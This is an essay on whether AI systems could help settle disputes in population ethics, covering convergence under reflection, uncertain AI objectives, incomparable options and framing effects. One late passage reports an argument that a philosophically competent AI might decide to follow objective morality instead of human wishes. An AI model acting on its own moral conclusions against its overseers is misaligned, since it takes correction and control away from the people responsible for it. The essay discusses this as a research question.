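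The plan works only if good reasoning about checkable questions is also good reasoning about ethics. Suppose two of the AIs forecast equally well, but one trusts its judgement about the world of drab lives and rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, while the other trusts the principles and accepts it. We can't use their forecasting records to decide which to believe. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reaching the right answers in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and gives odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that answer important moral questions correctly.

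### Is population ethics typical?

Population ethics may be a poor guide to what AI would do in the rest of ethics. Its questions involve numbers, so it is unusually easy to formalise, and it is well known partly because its conflicts are so hard. Generalising from it could therefore lead us to overestimate how often moral beliefs conflict.

Eckersley (2018) conjectures that other areas of ethics would yield impossibility results too if philosophers formalised them. Van Inwagen showed that the problem of free will has the same form, which gives the conjecture some support. But nobody has tried to formalise most of ethics, and a rule that leaves exceptions to judgement may not be precise enough to conflict with anything. AI systems could test the conjecture by formalising many debates and counting how many yield such results.

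People have also improved their moral views without proofs. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, notes that groups who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. People who don't exist can't do this, so population ethics may be a poor guide to areas where the people affected can speak for themselves, and a better one to questions about future people, animals and digital minds.

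### Which views survive reflection?

Strohmaier expects AI to be useful even where philosophers can't reach definite conclusions, because it will help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium". Philosophers usually seek equilibrium by revising both their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. AI systems could do this for thousands of combinations of views, in far more detail than people have time for. Strohmaier thinks philosophy will then depend much more on capital, since whoever pays for more computing can examine more counterexamples.

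The prediction doesn't require AI to be very original. Strohmaier accepts that models tend to dwell on minor technical points and that much of their prose is bad, but thinks they can already formalise published theories and test them against counterexamples on a large scale. Philosophy suits this kind of work because a question in one area often depends on results in another. In population ethics, for example, the case for lexical views depends on what makes a life go well, and Thornley's case against them uses probabilities. A system that could search all of philosophy for such connections might find objections that specialists had missed.

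It might also show that some positions aren't stable, as Francis's proof did for some people who accept only the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. But the total view, critical-level views and Knutsson's view could all survive, since their defenders already know the main objections and accept the consequences. Strohmaier also suggests exploring different ways of combining the judgements in the philosophical literature. One method might count every author equally, and another might give specialists more weight. If the methods supported different theories, we would have to choose a method. So the prediction may well be right, and the result could still be several stable views.

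### Would people agree after reflecting with AI?

Disagreement would matter less if everyone who reflected for long enough reached the same view. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays about improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) argues that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, a small disagreement about values could lead to the loss of much of that value.

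The *Convergence and Compromise* essay in that series argues that AI-assisted reflection probably won't produce enough agreement. It compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres can't end up more than 20 metres apart, but if each walks 100 miles they may end up 200 miles apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their agreement about health and poverty doesn't show that they would still agree after much more of it. AI could correct factual errors and point out mistakes in reasoning, but people might still start from different values and prefer different ways of reflecting.

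According to Forethought, if there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to come to agree, but they may find the truth too alien to want to act on it. If there are no such facts, Forethought says, ethics has many "free parameters", choices that nothing forces people to make the same way. These include how to trade one good against another, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, and how to resolve a conflict among one's own beliefs. Population ethicists face this last choice after each impossibility theorem. Dana and Eli, from the earlier example, disagreed even though neither had made a mistake that an AI adviser could correct.

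Carlsmith is also unsure that there is one correct way to reflect. He describes philosophy as a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as when we ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct extension, but we may still care that AI systems extend our concepts in a way we would endorse, which he calls "human-like" philosophy. But different people might endorse different extensions even after careful reflection, so developers would have to decide whose way of reflecting an AI should follow.

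Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about AI safety and decision theory, raises a different worry in Forethought's podcast episode *Could AI help solve philosophy?* He thinks AI systems may become very capable at science and coding before they become good at philosophy. We understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and Dai thinks it would be suspicious if the same methods succeeded equally well at both. He believes that people do make philosophical progress without experiments, but very slowly. He expects various groups to convince themselves that they have solved the important problems when no one has.

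Dai thinks lasting agreement would probably require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) that convinces everyone. In population ethics, that might be a method for deciding when to give up a plausible principle and when to accept an unwelcome conclusion. An AI system that found such a method would do more for the field than one that proved many more theorems. But a very persuasive AI might get everyone to accept a bad method, so agreement alone wouldn't show that the method was sound.

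Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. He proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the favoured answer. The systems that do best would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. If systems trained in different ways by different teams reached the same conclusions, that would be evidence for those conclusions.

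The strength of this evidence would depend on how independent the systems are. Two models might agree because they learned from the same books. Another Forethought podcast episode raises the risk that people will discard moral conclusions that seem too strange. This would be a particular problem in population ethics, where every consistent theory has some implication that most people find strange. A model might learn to omit these implications, or to avoid having a consistent view at all. If Bentham's Bulldog's ideal Kantian and ideal utilitarian reason equally well, as he allows they might, grading their reasoning won't show which is right.

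If people don't converge, they may still be able to trade. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a smaller group wants the greatest total welfare. The majority gets the Milky Way and the smaller group gets all the other accessible galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want.

This works less well for some population axiologies. Suppose ten billion people live in the Milky Way at level 100, and the smaller group fills the other galaxies with a trillion people at level 1. Total welfare doubles, but average welfare falls from 100 to about 2, so a supporter of the average view would lose nearly everything despite getting the whole Milky Way. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 5, the new lives would count as −4 trillion. Trade is easiest when each side cares mainly about its own region and doesn't think what happens elsewhere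 makes things worse. The groups could still agree to create fewer and better lives, but they would have to bargain over that too.

### Giving an AI an uncertain objective

Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems count against telling an AI system to maximise the good according to a single theory when it makes high-stakes decisions about human lives, because any fixed ranking of outcomes will violate some strong ethical intuition. He proposes giving such systems uncertain objectives instead, which could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several complete rankings.

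For example, in the version of Parfit's paradox where every step is an improvement, A has ten people at welfare level 100, A+ has ten at 101 and ten at 50, and B has twenty at 80. We want three comparisons to hold, but every complete ranking of A, A+ and B violates at least one.

| Ranking by | A+ better than A | B better than A+ | A better than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Yes | No |
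| Average welfare | No | Yes | Yes |
| The best-off person | Yes | No | Yes |

If the system gives each ranking a probability of one third, each comparison has a two-thirds chance of being true. No other probabilities would raise all three chances above two thirds, because every ranking violates at least one comparison, so the comparisons' chances of being false must add up to at least 1. If n comparisons conflict in this way, at least one must have a 1/n chance or more of being false.

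This bound is small for long proofs. The argument that led to the Repugnant Conclusion in 21 rounds has 42 steps, plus the claim that the first population is better than the last. Under Eckersley's result, the system could therefore be almost 98% confident in each of the 43 comparisons.

If a system ranks A+ above A and B above A+, it can't leave A and B unranked, because transitivity implies that B is better than A. To leave A and B unranked, it must also leave at least one of the other two pairs unranked.

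One objection is that uncertainty may make no difference to how the system behaves. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an AI whose goal depends on a coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If the AI can never learn how the coin landed, it will act as if it had a single fixed goal. The same is true of the rankings in the table if the system weights each ranking's values by the probability that the ranking is correct. With a probability of one third for each, A scores 400, A+ about 562 and B about 587, so the system ranks the populations as the total view does. Greaves and Ord also found that the total view tends to dominate in large populations.

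Uncertainty matters if the system can learn something relevant, because an AI that expects later research or public debate to change its probabilities has a reason to avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. So Eckersley's proposal is more useful if people can make progress on the premises than if every argument leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Unranked pairs raise a different problem, as Eckersley acknowledges, because the system still has to act. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, explains that a system facing several unranked options must weigh them, pick one arbitrarily or ask a person. Weighing them brings back the ranking the designers wanted to avoid, and asking a person every time is too slow for a system that makes millions of decisions. Spizzirri prefers systems whose values remain open to revision, but says nobody yet knows whether they are achievable.

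The theorems also support Eckersley's conclusion only for people who are unsure which condition to reject. A committed total theorist already has a consistent objective and accepts its implications. The case for uncertainty is stronger when a system acts for many people who disagree, since any fixed ranking would impose one group's answer on the others.

### What to leave for later

Even if every trade-off were known, someone would still have to choose. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules and recorded total deaths, how access varied between regions, how far organs travelled, and how sick the recipients were. They could reject any rule that another rule matched or beat on every measure. The remaining rules each did better on one measure and worse on another, and the researchers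 left policymakers to choose among them.

AI-assisted researchers could prepare a similar map for population ethics, but it wouldn't show which choices are difficult. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both survive this kind of filtering, since each gives us something the other doesn't. People know at once that this isn't a hard choice, but the map lists only what we gain and lose, not how much each thing matters.

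People can begin to supply that information now, but current methods lose some of it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice, when collecting preferences to train AI, of making people pick one of two options even if they think the two can't be compared. Researchers could also let people answer "neither", then test whether they mean that the options are equally good or that they can't be compared. Suppose someone ranks neither ten people at 100 nor 1,000 people at 3 above the other. If they think the two are equally good, they should prefer the ten once those people are raised to 101. If they still have no preference, the populations are incomparable for them, and an AI acting for them shouldn't treat the choice as a tie.

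How much else to do now depends on what we expect from later reflection. If people with AI help would probably converge, most questions in population ethics can wait, and the priority is to reach that point safely and with AI that is good at philosophy. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith recommends putting better-informed future generations in a position to solve such problems. If people probably wouldn't converge, they also need to agree on fair ways to bargain before one group can impose its own theory. Dai's concerns suggest doing more work now on how to judge philosophical reasoning, since people will need this to decide whether to trust what AI tells them.

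Many AI systems can do useful work before anyone settles these questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes holding an AI to standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than to anyone's preferences. An assistant helping a minister with childcare policy could explain where the total and average views disagree without choosing between them. Carlsmith suggests first building AI that follows instructions and doesn't try to escape control, then using it to help with harder philosophical problems.

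A system that does serious moral research may be harder to keep in such a role. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a good researcher should be uncertain about the nature of values, and so can't be sure that serving human wishes is right. If there is an objective morality, perhaps the system ought to follow that instead of human wishes. Developers therefore need to decide whether a system that researches population ethics may act on its conclusions or only report them.

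Some questions can't be left for better AI to answer. Carlsmith's main example is what counts as manipulation, because people will rely on advanced AI for research and advice long before they have settled that question. An AI may know that someone will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it is presented. Population ethics is especially open to this. A person might reject the Repugnant Conclusion if an assistant describes a life barely worth living as nothing but muzak and potatoes, but accept it if the assistant describes the life of someone who is glad to be alive.
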